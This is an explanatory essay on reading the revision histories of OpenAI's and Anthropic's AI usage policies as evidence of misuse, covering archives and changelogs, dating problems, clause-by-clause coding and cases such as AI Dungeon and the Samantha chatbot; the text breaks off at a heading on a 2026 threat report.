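# Reading the revision history of AI usage policies as a record of misuse

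## What are these documents, and how are their old versions recovered?

An AI usage policy is a company's binding set of rules on what people may do with its models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and many of their competitors publish one. Typical rules forbid fraud, harassment, weapons development and the sexual exploitation of children, and a user who breaks them can lose their account. Companies also revise these rules, and OpenAI's changelog, its own list of revisions, has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026. OpenAI added or loosened a prohibition in some revisions and mostly rearranged the wording in others.

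Old versions of the rules survive in archives kept by the companies and by others. Because companies disclose misuse only in part, a reader might use these versions as evidence of it, inferring that a company added a rule because someone had already done what the rule forbids. OpenAI gives this reading some support in its *Usage policies* (2026), where it writes that "people are using our systems in new ways every day" and that it updates the rules to protect users better or to keep the rules from being too restrictive.

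Companies also forbid things nobody has tried. Observed misuse is harmful or forbidden use that a company has detected on its own service. Anticipated misuse is harmful use that a company forbids because it expects it, without having seen it. Either can produce the same line of policy. OpenAI bans the use of its services to develop weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, but a careful lawyer would write that ban before the service had any customers. In the oldest changelog entry, from 26 February 2021, OpenAI "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". A rule that specific was probably a response to something OpenAI had seen, but that may have been a developer's proposal rather than a working spam tool, since developers in those years had to submit their applications for approval.

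### Which documents bind users

Companies write four kinds of document that bear on misuse, but only the usage policy (often called an "acceptable use policy") binds the user, through the contract. OpenAI's terms for people who build apps inside ChatGPT incorporate the usage policies by reference, so agreeing to the terms means agreeing to the policies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let the company limit a user's access to features, or suspend or terminate the account, when it learns of a violation. A link alone does not make a document binding. When AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, compared the terms of six chatbot providers, it counted a linked document only if the provider clearly named it as part of the terms, and left out pages that only offered guidance.

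A company publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A transparency report gives periodic counts of enforcement, such as accounts banned or child abuse reports filed. A threat report contains case studies of misuse that the company detected and stopped. None of these obliges a user to do anything. A threat report describes observed misuse directly, whereas a usage policy is indirect evidence at best. But a company can hardly keep its usage policy private, because users cannot follow rules they have never seen.

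The published policy does not contain every rule that applies. In its November 2026 policy, OpenAI reserves the right to grant exceptions to particular partners case by case. A firm in a forbidden industry may therefore have a contract that permits what the public page prohibits, and outsiders would not know.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) gives the best picture of these documents in their early form. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) For each of thirty developers, Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, looked for the text that bound users, first in the terms of service, then in the licence of the developer's main model, then in any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. Klyman went through the policies line by line and listed every distinct category of prohibited use, 127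 in all. Klyman then scored each policy 1 or 0 on each category, giving a 1 only where the policy's wording was nearly identical to the category.

Twenty-six of the thirty policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and the same number prohibited harassment or abuse. Medical advice appeared in eight, weapons in seven, and plagiarism in four. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses. OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each, and the startup Writer had 14.

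Those totals may not reflect the misuse each developer saw. In April 2024 Anthropic had nearly five times as many prohibitions as Writer, but this is more likely due to drafting style than to more varied misuse by its customers. Some developers list each prohibited use, while others cover the same ground in one broad sentence. Some prohibitions are also copied: more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence, including its prohibitions, regardless of what misuse their makers had seen.

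Klyman also found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their rules. In a companion post, Klyman cited a 2023 Stanford survey of ten leading developers, in which three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification when they enforced them. An outsider in 2024 could therefore read what companies prohibited but mostly could not learn what misuse they had caught. A single snapshot of a policy also could not show when a rule was added, so dating a rule requires earlier versions.

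### Rebuilding a policy's history

If a company keeps a changelog, the work starts there. OpenAI's is at the end of its policy. It gives candidate dates and the company's own description of each revision, though some descriptions are nearly useless for this purpose. The whole entry for 9 March 2022 is "Refactored into 'App Review'".

The next source is the company's own archive of earlier versions, though many companies do not offer one. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) found that, of the romantic AI platforms it studied, only Grok gave access to previous terms of service. For Grok's users outside special jurisdictions, the company treats a new "Effective Date" at the top of the document as sufficient notice of a change. OpenAI's policy page linked to the previous version on 3 October 2025, but the link was gone by 7 November. The November 2026 text has one again.

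Explanatory pages are easier to lose than the policies. In October 2025 OpenAI linked its new text to a help-centre article about the changes. That address now holds OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), so anyone who wants the 2025 explanation needs a copy saved by someone else. OpenAI has already overwritten the 2026 article once too. In the earlier version, *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026), OpenAI told users that the previous version of the policies "remains in effect" until 20 November.

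Researchers therefore need captures, which are copies that an archive or a tracker saved at a known time. The technique is older than chatbots. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a line of work on website privacy policies that includes a dataset of a million documents. For AI companies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) used the Internet Archive and the changelogs of bug-bounty platforms to recover old versions of the rules that 48 vendors set for outsiders who report security flaws, and extracted 205 separate changes. For two vendors, no archived pages were available, so the researchers used public announcements instead.

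*Silent Revision* (2026) sets the strictest standard of proof. It studies a related kind of document, the catastrophic-risk policies of twelve AI developers, but its procedure also works for usage policies. The researchers established each list of versions from the developers' own pages first, then from announcement posts, then from Internet Archive captures. A commercial tracker could suggest that a version existed but could never be the only proof. The researchers also did not infer a missing version from a gap in the numbering. They stored each file with a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that changes if even one letter of the file changes. They filed the developer's own account of the revision with each version, so readers can check the account against the text.

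The main independent source for usage policies is Open Terms Archive, a public project that records the terms of online services and publishes the results as open data. It has two collections on generative AI. The older one began on 26 September 2023 at the law school clinic of Sciences Po in Paris, as part of a research project on whether AI services complied with draft laws. At one point Open Terms Archive listed 40 services and 122 documents in it. Volunteers have since taken over the collection, which now covers 48 services and 141 documents, checked twice a day. The newer collection comes from the University of Bremen, where the Platform Governance Archive has long done the same for social media. It started on 11 November 2025 and, by Open Terms Archive's count, covers 56 documents from 12 services, also checked twice a day.

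When it works, a check every twelve hours can date the appearance of a new text to within half a day. However, the archive has considerable gaps. Ten of the fourteen entries in OpenAI's changelog are older than the first collection, and both collections hold only English-language documents. The project asks volunteers to help restore "failing terms", so tracking of individual documents does break. Open Terms Archive's page for the older collection also gives an end date of 1 December 2025, which wrongly suggests that tracking stopped. According to the project's underlying data, tracking moved from a server in London to one in Dublin on 2 December and has no end date there.

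*Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures*, which Open Terms Archive published in April 2026, suggests that company announcements are not a sufficient record of policy changes, because companies sometimes change what users may do and disclose it only in the policy text. The study covers no AI service. It looked at policy updates by YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in the United States, mostly from August to December 2025, and sorted them by how early the company gave notice, through which channel, and whether users could consent or opt out. Seven of its fourteen examples came with no advance notice. When YouTube took colloidal silver off its list of harmful substances and LinkedIn banned political advertising, the only public trace was the policy text. LinkedIn did not announce a change about using data to train AI even there. The researchers picked examples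 to illustrate a range of practices, so seven in fourteen is not an estimate of how often companies give no notice. They also misfiled a YouTube update under thirty days' notice or more, although its two dates are fifteen days apart. Neither problem undermines the finding that some changes appear only in the policy text, since one example is enough to show that.

With the versions in hand, one compares each text with the next and gives every difference a code. OpenAI's texts of October 2025 and November 2026 supply most of the types:

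- An addition brings in something new. In 2026 OpenAI began to require its approval for services that resell direct access to its models.
- A merger puts two old rules into one. OpenAI had separate lines on dangerous challenges for minors and on minors' access to age-restricted goods, and it joined them.
- A rewording leaves the rule where it was. "Keep minors safe" became "Keep young people safe".
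- A narrowing keeps a rule but applies it to fewer people or acts. The clause on professional advice, below, is one.
- A removal deletes a rule. None of the prohibitions of October 2025 disappeared outright.

Only additions bear directly on the inference, and they are easy to overcount. OpenAI's 2026 text lists "sextortion" (threatening to expose someone's sexual images) beside grooming, and the 2025 text does not include the word. But in 2025 OpenAI already prohibited any use of its services to exploit or sexualise anyone under 18, so the new word only named conduct towards children that was already against the rules. A new name may still hint at new cases, but less strongly than a new rule would. Klyman's test of near-identical wording, if applied across time, would wrongly count an old rule on grooming as removed and a new one as added.

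### Alerts without changes

Between May and July 2026, ConductAtlas, a commercial service that monitors companies' legal documents, flagged a change in OpenAI's usage policy five times, but OpenAI changed no rules in those months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026) attributes the 23 May alert to a change in the page's language menu. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the list of languages disappeared from the page header on 25 June, and ConductAtlas reported its return on 29 June. ConductAtlas also attributed the 29 July alert to the language menu and header.

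ConductAtlas labelled its alert of 26 July an "acceptable use change" with two modified sentences, but reported in the same record that the text before and after was identical. The side-by-side comparison from ConductAtlas (2026) shows that straight apostrophes had turned into curly ones in a few lines of the changelog. The items in OpenAI's list of prohibitions do not end in full stops, so the comparison treated the last prohibitions and the first lines of the changelog as one sentence. A changed apostrophe in the changelog therefore counted as a change to a sentence about fraud and election interference, which probably explains the label.

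ConductAtlas rated all five alerts low in severity, and readers can see from the records that the rules did not change. Counting the alerts alone would give five revisions when there were none. Researchers can avoid this error by stripping out menus and headers, making the punctuation uniform, and reading the differences that remain. They should also check that each capture holds the right document. ConductAtlas marks some of its older captures as predating the automated identity checks it introduced in October 2026.

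OpenAI also sometimes edits its policy without recording the change in the changelog, and readers can find such edits only by comparing captures. Databricks, a data-software company, keeps two printouts of the policy in its online documentation. In the printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) from 3 October 2025, OpenAI promises to hold people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services. The 7 November printout has "inappropriate use" instead. The first wording was obviously a slip, but both printouts have the same effective date and the same changelog.

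### Publication date and effective date

The printout of 3 October shows a more serious way to misdate a revision. It contains the full text of a version that OpenAI's changelog dates 29 October 2025, twenty-six days later. The changelog gives the effective date, when the new version began to bind users, but OpenAI had already published the text. The print header reads "10/3/25", which could also mean 10 March, but the page's footer lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

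The changelog is inconsistent, so no single rule can correct for this. The next entry is dated 21 October 2026, thirty days before its rules took effect on 20 November. Reading every changelog date as an effective date therefore puts the 2026 rules in force a month too early, while reading every one as a publication date puts the 2025 text at least twenty-six days too late. Anthropic's latest revision has a similar gap. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* lists it under 9 October 2026, with an effective date of 12 November.

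A month matters because misuse can have prompted a rule only if it came first. Suppose a scandal over some use of ChatGPT had broken on 15 October 2025 and OpenAI's new text forbade that use. The printout shows that the rule was already in place twelve days earlier, but going by the changelog, the company would seem to have responded two weeks after the scandal. It is therefore safest to date a rule by the earliest capture that contains its words. Even that gives only the latest possible date for the company's decision, since somebody had to draft the text and get it approved. Trackers do not always help. ConductAtlas's alert about the language menu gives an "effective date" of 23 May 2026, which is the day its software detected the menu.

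### One clause in two versions

OpenAI's rule on professional advice is a one-sentence example of the whole procedure. Both versions of the rule appear in a list of prohibited uses of the company's services.

| Part of the clause | October 2025 | November 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | "provision of tailored advice" | "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" | Narrowing |
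| Kind of advice | Advice that requires a licence, with law and medicine as examples | Advice that requires a licence, without examples | Rewording |
| Exception | A licensed professional is appropriately involved | The same | No change |
| Claims about the AI | None | Users may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials or authorisation | Addition |

The 2025 wording left unclear who had to be providing the medical or legal advice. Read broadly, it covered a person who asked ChatGPT what to do about a rash, and a person who used it to write legal advice for a neighbour. The narrower 2026 wording applies to people who build or offer tools for others. It clearly excludes the person with the rash and seems to exclude the person helping a neighbour.

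The deletion of the words "legal or medical" is better coded as a rewording than as a removal. Coding it as a removal could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI now allows medical advice from any chatbot. The clause's general words still cover medical advice that requires a licence. In a different clause of the same policy, on automating high-stakes actions without human review, OpenAI also still lists both "legal" and "medical" among the sensitive areas.

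OpenAI may well have added the sentence forbidding people to present an AI as a licensed professional because it had caught them doing so. People might equally have been doing it on other companies' services, or OpenAI's lawyers might have foreseen it, and the sentence would look the same in each case. The clause as a whole has a plausible history that involves no misuse. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treated the 2025 version as a way to shift liability to users. Such rules were also common by then. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as they stood in November 2025 and found a professional-advice clause in those of Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

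The narrowing may be the better record of how people used ChatGPT, though that use was ordinary. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's restrictions on medical use fit poorly with ChatGPT Health, which the company launched on 7 January 2026. OpenAI said at the launch that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. On the broad reading of the 2025 clause, many of them were breaking the rules. A company in that position has an obvious reason to rewrite the clause so that it applies only to those who build tools for others.

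OpenAI did not mention any of this when it announced the revision. Its changelog entry and help-centre article list the training of rival models, protections for children and teenagers, high-stakes uses, national security and resellers of model access. Neither lists professional advice, so a historian who relied on the changelog alone would not know that the clause had changed.

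## What does OpenAI's policy history show, from 2021 to 2026?

OpenAI names no incident in the fourteen entries in its changelog. It mentions specific things users may not do in only two entries. In the first, it says they may not build Tweet and Instagram generators, and in the last, that they may not use its models to train other models. In most of the others, OpenAI describes how it rearranged the policy document or changed how it reviews applications.

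The pace of revision doesn't show the amount of misuse either. Nine of the fourteen entries predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Until then, its customers were some tens of thousands of developers. OpenAI has logged only five revisions in the four years since, while its users have grown to hundreds of millions. If revisions rose and fell with misuse, this record would mean that misuse became rarer after the general public started using OpenAI's products.

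The early entries are still the better evidence because OpenAI was then writing rules for particular kinds of application. A narrower rule leaves fewer things the company could have been reacting to.

### Case-by-case approval, 2021 to 2022

OpenAI had usage rules before it had a changelog. In June 2020 it began giving developers access to GPT-3, then its most capable language model, through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model. In the launch post, OpenAI promised to end access for "obviously harmful use-cases, such as harassment, spam, radicalization, or astroturfing". (Astroturfing is passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one.) The API was only just opening, so this list can hardly have come from customers' behaviour. But in a Q&A last updated in September 2020, OpenAI also promised to draw "finer-grained categories" for worrying uses as it gained experience.

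The line on Tweet and Instagram generators looks like one of those finer categories. It came five months later, on 26 February 2021, and singles out a type of product that would be useful for spam and astroturfing. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, told readers that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an app was to submit it for approval, and OpenAI said on its request form that it would answer, typically within two business days. OpenAI may therefore have written the line in response to a run of such submissions rather than any spam. The word "clarified" also suggests this, because OpenAI presumably had some ban already and restated it after developers had misread it or kept asking. Two weeks later, on 12 March, it added "detailed case-by-case requirements", which also suggests that its staff had many applications to judge.

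The public evidence on GPT-3 and tweets shows that the model could write them and that developers wanted to use it for social media, but it doesn't show abuse. In an early test for AI Weirdness' *This is the OpenAI API. It makes spookily good twitter bots*, about 19 in 20 imitations of a dog-rating Twitter account were reasonable, but the rest went badly wrong, and the blogger did not think the bots were ready to run unsupervised. In 2021, a developer opened the thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?* on OpenAI's forum. The developer understood the rules to forbid text that users could paste straight into social media, and asked whether a writing assistant would be banned too. The reply was that OpenAI wanted to prevent "endless amounts of misinformation", so a tool that only reworked the user's own words was probably fine. Developers evidently saw the rule as a precaution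 against influence campaigns.

OpenAI later dropped the ban, and its changelog did not mention tweets again. A policy text that probably dates from 2022, since it refers to the App Review procedure, let developers build social media applications if OpenAI approved them first. *Get Started*, by the Korean blogger 솔웅 (2023), copies the version of 9 November 2022. That copy has broad headings such as "Spam" and "Trying to influence politics" and does not mention tweets, though it may lack details that the page hid behind those headings. A month after that version, *Generate Tweet texts using OpenAI’s GPT-3 model with this app* (Schriefer, 2022) openly advertised the kind of generator that OpenAI had ruled out in 2021.

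In 2022 OpenAI changed how it looked for spam made with GPT-3, so its policy changes don't show that people had stopped trying to produce it. OpenAI reorganised its rules around App Review in March and around categories of application in June, then loosened the review. From October developers could launch as soon as they had submitted an app, provided it complied with the policies and they sent an identifier for each end user, as the registration form required. In November OpenAI stopped requiring registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring, which it expected to prevent misuse more effectively and with less friction for developers. A company that can monitor what users generate can forbid spam while allowing tweet generators, whereas one that checks products before launch has reason to ban the whole type of product.

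OpenAI has changed the wording of the changelog itself. A copy of the February 2023 version has "Tweet / Instagram generators" where the changelog now has "Tweet and Instagram generators". The edit is harmless, but it means researchers need saved copies of the changelog as well as the rules.

### AI Dungeon and the content guidelines

The best-known misuse of GPT-3 in these years took place in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude in which players typed their characters' actions and the model wrote what happened next. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI used a new monitoring system and found in April 2021 that the game was generating stories of sexual encounters involving children in response to some players' text. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude turned on a filter within weeks, and players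 protested. Some complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning.

Latitude's later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, attributes a particular rule to a particular incident, which the changelog does not do. Latitude recalls that after the stories came to light, OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit content depicting the sexual exploitation of children. But OpenAI logged no revision between 12 March and 4 August 2021, and sources closer to the events do not mention a new rule. According to Utah Business, the stories already violated OpenAI's terms of service. In an April 2021 statement quoted by ActuIA, Latitude said the content violated its own policies. WIRED reported that Latitude had been banning players for such stories before OpenAI's warning.

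The accounts may be compatible. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but WIRED found that it had not required this of Latitude. It did so after April, which could easily have felt to Latitude like a new content policy even if OpenAI's public rules had not changed. If so, the most important change was to one customer's conditions, and an archive of public policies would not show it. OpenAI may also have revised a separate content document that the changelog did not then cover.

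OpenAI added a "Content guidelines" section to the logged document on 15 November 2021, nearly seven months after Latitude introduced its filter. Three days later, OpenAI (2021) published nine categories of forbidden content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult, political, spam, deception and malware. Neither OpenAI nor Latitude connects this list with AI Dungeon. The wording also fits the episode poorly, because no category mentions children and "adult" covers any content meant to arouse sexual excitement.

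OpenAI's reason for barring adult content makes some influence plausible. The company said its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use", and Latitude had the same problem. One player, who had downloaded several hundred thousand stories through a security flaw, analysed 188,000 of them and found words suggesting sexual content in 31 percent. Sexual stories involving only adults were a popular use of the game, and any filter had to separate them from those involving children. On this explanation, the ban reflects the weakness of OpenAI's filters as much as users' behaviour. OpenAI wrote that it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the filters improved.

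A simpler explanation for the timing is that OpenAI needed written rules once it stopped choosing its API customers. It published the nine categories in the same post that announced the end of the API waiting list. Developers in supported countries could now sign up and start immediately.

The first surviving version with a heading on child sexual abuse material is dated 15 February 2023. OpenAI's monitoring had detected AI Dungeon stories that put children in sexual scenes twenty-two months earlier, in April 2021. Players had noticed the game writing such scenes from its early months, after its launch in December 2019, when it still ran on an older OpenAI model. Someone who had only the policy versions might instead look for the cause of the new heading in ChatGPT's first winter.

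The software also caused some of the supposed misuse. Latitude, the company that makes AI Dungeon, acknowledges that unsafe material had got into the data it used to adapt OpenAI's model, and that the underlying model also contained such material. The game sometimes wrote forbidden scenes that players had not asked for, and Latitude banned some of those players. A rule or ban count based on this episode would have reflected the model's faults as well as users' conduct.

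### What OpenAI expected and what it met

In March 2022 OpenAI published an account of the misuse it had seen so far, which offers a rare chance to compare its rules with that misuse. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and colleagues report that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had worried most about influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway opinion by deception. It had based its guidelines and detection systems on risks it anticipated from research, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It then found a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

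The rules at the time were the nine content categories from November 2021. The table pairs them by subject with the cases in the March 2022 account, because OpenAI did not match cases to categories itself.

| Category in the rules | OpenAI's account four months later | Kind of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Misleading political content, a risk it had planned for | Anticipated |
| Malware | Malware written with Codex, a risk it had planned for | Anticipated |
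| Deception | Disinformation, its main early concern | Anticipated, perhaps also observed |
| Spam | Promotions for dubious medical products | Observed |
| Hate | Role-play of racist fantasies | Observed |
| Adult | Erotic output, which it found to correlate with misuse | Observed, without a described case |
| Harassment, violence, self-harm | Automatic classifiers for such content, but no described case | Unclear |

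A reader could not have worked out the last column from the rules alone. OpenAI wrote every category in the same form, a word or two followed by a short definition, so "malware" looks no more hypothetical than "spam". The details that would identify the real cases, the medical products and the racist role-play, appear only in the account.

The rule against spam both anticipated misuse and applied to misuse that OpenAI later saw in practice. OpenAI listed spam as grounds for termination when it opened the API in 2020, before it had many customers. It later described some misuse as a type it had "anticipated but didn't expect to be so prevalent". Because the rule predates the spam, its date doesn't show when the medical promotions began.

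The account also helps explain some changelog entries. OpenAI added information about code generation on 4 August 2021, the same month it released Codex to developers. It more likely did so because of the new product than because it had caught a customer writing malware, since it lists malware from Codex among the risks it had anticipated.

Another case is OpenAI's limits on text length. Earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI first concentrated on long texts and capped how much the model could produce at once. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short content that amplifies misleading material might be the greater risk. This fits the entry of 19 January 2022, which simplified the guidelines on copywriting and article writing without giving a reason. In February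 2021, however, OpenAI's ban on tweet generators was already restricting short texts, while its length limits were aimed at long ones. The ban may have been a first lesson from experience or just another part of OpenAI's worry about propaganda.

One admission in OpenAI's account supports reading rules as traces of misuse. OpenAI writes that it was slower to deal with some misuse "in cases where we did not have clear policies on the subject", and that it got better at revising those policies. In some cases, then, the misuse came before the rule, but OpenAI does not identify those cases. Its two examples of unexpected misuse do not obviously match any changelog entry, and it does not mention AI Dungeon.

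### A single policy after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

On 15 February 2023, eleven weeks after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI merged its separate use-case and content policies into one. It applied the new policy to all users of its models, tools and services, whereas the previous version had been written for API customers. It added that the policies "may change as we learn more about use and abuse of our models". In the changelog, it mentioned only the merger and "more specific guidance" for high-risk industries.

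OpenAI's rules on law, healthcare and finance tightened considerably between November 2022 and February 2023. In November, developers working in these fields had to test the model thoroughly, explain its limits and have expertise in the field. In February, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed the information, as well as telling people whether they had a given health condition. Between the two versions, millions of people had begun to ask ChatGPT such questions, and OpenAI may have been responding to what it saw. But it had already classed these fields as risky before ChatGPT existed, and it cites no case of harm.

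In this version, OpenAI required chatbots to disclose that they were AI, a requirement with a precedent in its earlier rules. When Harish asked about disclosure on the company's developer forum, in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, the reply quoted the "use-case guidelines", as the document was called until November 2021. Those guidelines already disallowed apps that misled users into thinking a human was responding.

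OpenAI also required products that simulate another person to have that person's explicit consent or carry a label such as "simulated" or "parody", with an exception for historical public figures. The rule closely fits the case of Samantha, a GPT-3 chatbot built by the programmer Jason Rohrer. He let others customise it, and one man turned it into a likeness of his dead fiancée. NDTV (2021) reported that OpenAI gave Rohrer the choice of limiting the project or closing it, and asked for an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI ended his access around the start of September 2021. OpenAI may have had Samantha in mind when it wrote the rule, but the rule came nearly a year and a half later, when many other developers could have been building imitations of people. OpenAI was also able to act against Rohrer without the rule, and it logged no policy revision until November 2021.

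The revision of 10 January 2024 split the policy into a universal list and lists for particular services. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a note for Open Terms Archive, Bai (2024) found that the universal list mostly restated existing restrictions with added examples. The new rules were for people who build on the API or make custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users adapt and share. These developers could not target children under 13 or ask end users for sensitive identifiers. In the GPT Store, where people publish custom GPTs, OpenAI banned profanity in names, graphic violence in logos, and GPTs aimed at "fostering romantic companionship".

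The last of these is as specific as the ban on tweet generators, but the store opened on the same day as the revision, so OpenAI had not yet seen how visitors would use it. People had been able to make custom GPTs for about two months, so OpenAI could have seen romantic ones. More likely, it was deciding what it wanted in its store, and a company may not want companion chatbots there even if nobody has misused one.

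In the changelog, OpenAI described this revision as making the policy "clearer". The Independent reported that the revision removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses, a substantive change that the changelog's description did not indicate.

Later in January OpenAI banned a developer over a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) cites the case as an example of OpenAI enforcing its usage policies. OpenAI had prohibited campaign content since at least November 2021, and its policy also barred impersonation without consent. The company logged no revision for another year. So a publicly known violation can lead to no revision when the existing rules already cover it.

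### Universal rules, 2025 to 2026

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws". The first bans in the European Union's AI Act took effect four days later, and they explain the change better than any incident does. Two months later OpenAI relaxed its approach to images without recording the change in its changelog. Willison (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, noted that OpenAI loosened its rules on acceptable use when it released image generation in GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a focus on preventing real-world harm. Some of this probably concerned what the model would refuse, which OpenAI doesn't have to set out in its usage policy. Even so, the omission means the changelog is not a full history of what OpenAI allowed.

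In the revision dated 29 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the lists for separate services with a single set of rules. The rules include several harms to children that were not among the headings of February 2023, such as "promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise behavior to minors", shaming minors' bodies, and dangerous challenges. OpenAI could have added these lines in any of the revisions in between, and it did not mention children in the changelog until October 2026.

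The 2025 rules on eating disorders and dangerous challenges are precise, but precision is weaker evidence of observed misuse in 2025 than in 2021. Social media companies had been writing rules on both subjects for years, and OpenAI could have adapted theirs. In February 2021 there were hardly any rules for commercial language models to copy, so a line about tweet generators almost had to come from OpenAI's own forecasts or its own customers. The most specific early lines are therefore the most informative in the whole history, though even the best of them shows only that OpenAI had a particular product in mind.

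By 2025 OpenAI was also publishing threat reports on named operations, so its usage policy was no longer the main public record of misuse. The longest changelog entry is dated 21 October 2026, but in the article explaining it, OpenAI mentions no incident and describes the changes on children and high-stakes uses as clarifications.

OpenAI changed its rule on "high-stakes uses" more than that description suggests. In 2025 it prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. In 2026 it extended this to "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The added words describe what an AI agent does when it pays a bill or files a form for someone, so OpenAI probably rewrote the rule for a new kind of product. An agent may already have filed something it should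 not have, but OpenAI could have made this change without such a case.

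## What does Anthropic's policy history show, from 2023 to 2026?

Anthropic sometimes names the misuse behind a rule, which OpenAI does not do in its changelog. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the latest revision "draws on new patterns of misuse" in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, and links to the company's threat report on them. When Anthropic announced a new section on computer intrusion in 2025, it pointed to an earlier threat report.

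In these statements, Anthropic confirmed that misuse influenced some of its rules. This makes its policy history the best case for reading rules as a record of misuse. It also lets us test whether a reader who had only the old versions would have picked out the right rules and dated the misuse correctly.

### The five versions

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, gives the effective dates of the five texts in Anthropic's version history.

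| Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Oldest listed version, with one list of prohibited uses for everyone and a second for businesses |
| 6 June 2024 | Universal rules for all users; the ban on political campaigning now covers individuals too |
| 26 June 2024 | No change to the general weapons clause or the ban on campaign content |
| 15 September 2025 | New section on computer intrusion; narrower ban on campaign content |
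| 12 November 2026 | New section on deceptive campaigns; more detail on weapons and surveillance; no more blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting |

The oldest text, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), was already broad. It prohibited malware, unauthorised access to computers, weapons design, tracking people without their consent, and "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (running networks of accounts that pose as independent people). This version was in force in April 2024, when Anthropic's list of prohibited uses was the longest among the thirty developers Klyman compared. A company that starts with such a long list will seldom encounter misuse it has not already forbidden.

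Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in the version of 6 June, extended the ban on political campaigning from businesses to all users. The US presidential election five months later is enough to explain the timing. The policy also banned using Claude to sort people by their biometric data, and its list of traits, from race to trade union membership, nearly repeats the wording of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had passed that March. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* shows that the company was also revising its legal documents for Europe at the time, naming its Irish subsidiary as the controller of European users' data. The biometric rule looks like the work of lawyers preparing for that market, though on its own it could be mistaken for a reaction to something a customer had done.

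The third version took effect twenty days after the second. Press reports from August 2025 describe the old weapons clause and the ban on campaign content as still in force, so Anthropic had not changed either. Such a quick revision was more likely made to correct an error or a legal detail than to respond to serious misuse discovered in those twenty days.

### The 2025 section on computer intrusion

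Anthropic announced its next revision in August 2025, and Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that it would take effect on 15 September. The revision added a section titled "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". According to *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the section forbids using Claude to write or spread malware, to look for security flaws or take advantage of them, and to build tools for denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable by overloading it.

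Anthropic cited its March 2025 threat report, which describes observed misuse, as evidence of these dangers. But its main reason for the section was that Claude had gained agentic capabilities, meaning it could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities brought new risks, "including potential for scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks". The word "potential" suggests anticipated misuse. The section therefore seems to respond to both observed and anticipated misuse, and Anthropic's announcement does not separate the two.

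All three prohibitions also had older versions. In 2023 Anthropic already banned malware, unauthorised access and violating the "availability" of a computer system, which covers denial-of-service attacks. In June 2024 it filed intrusion under privacy and malware under fraud. The 2025 section is therefore best coded as a merger of existing rules with added detail, not as evidence that people had only just begun using Claude for hacking.

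*Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, an article from The Verge, pointed out another change in this revision that Anthropic's announcement did not highlight. The company had previously prohibited weapons in general terms and now named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with high-yield explosives. This is probably the most alarming line in the whole history, but it does not necessarily mean that a user had tried to build such a weapon. The article notes that in May 2025 Anthropic had introduced "AI Safety Level 3" protections, stricter safeguards adopted in case its newer models could help people make these weapons. Those safeguards are based on what a model might be able to do, so the company would have had reason to spell out the ban even if nobody had tried.

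### The threat report of September 2026

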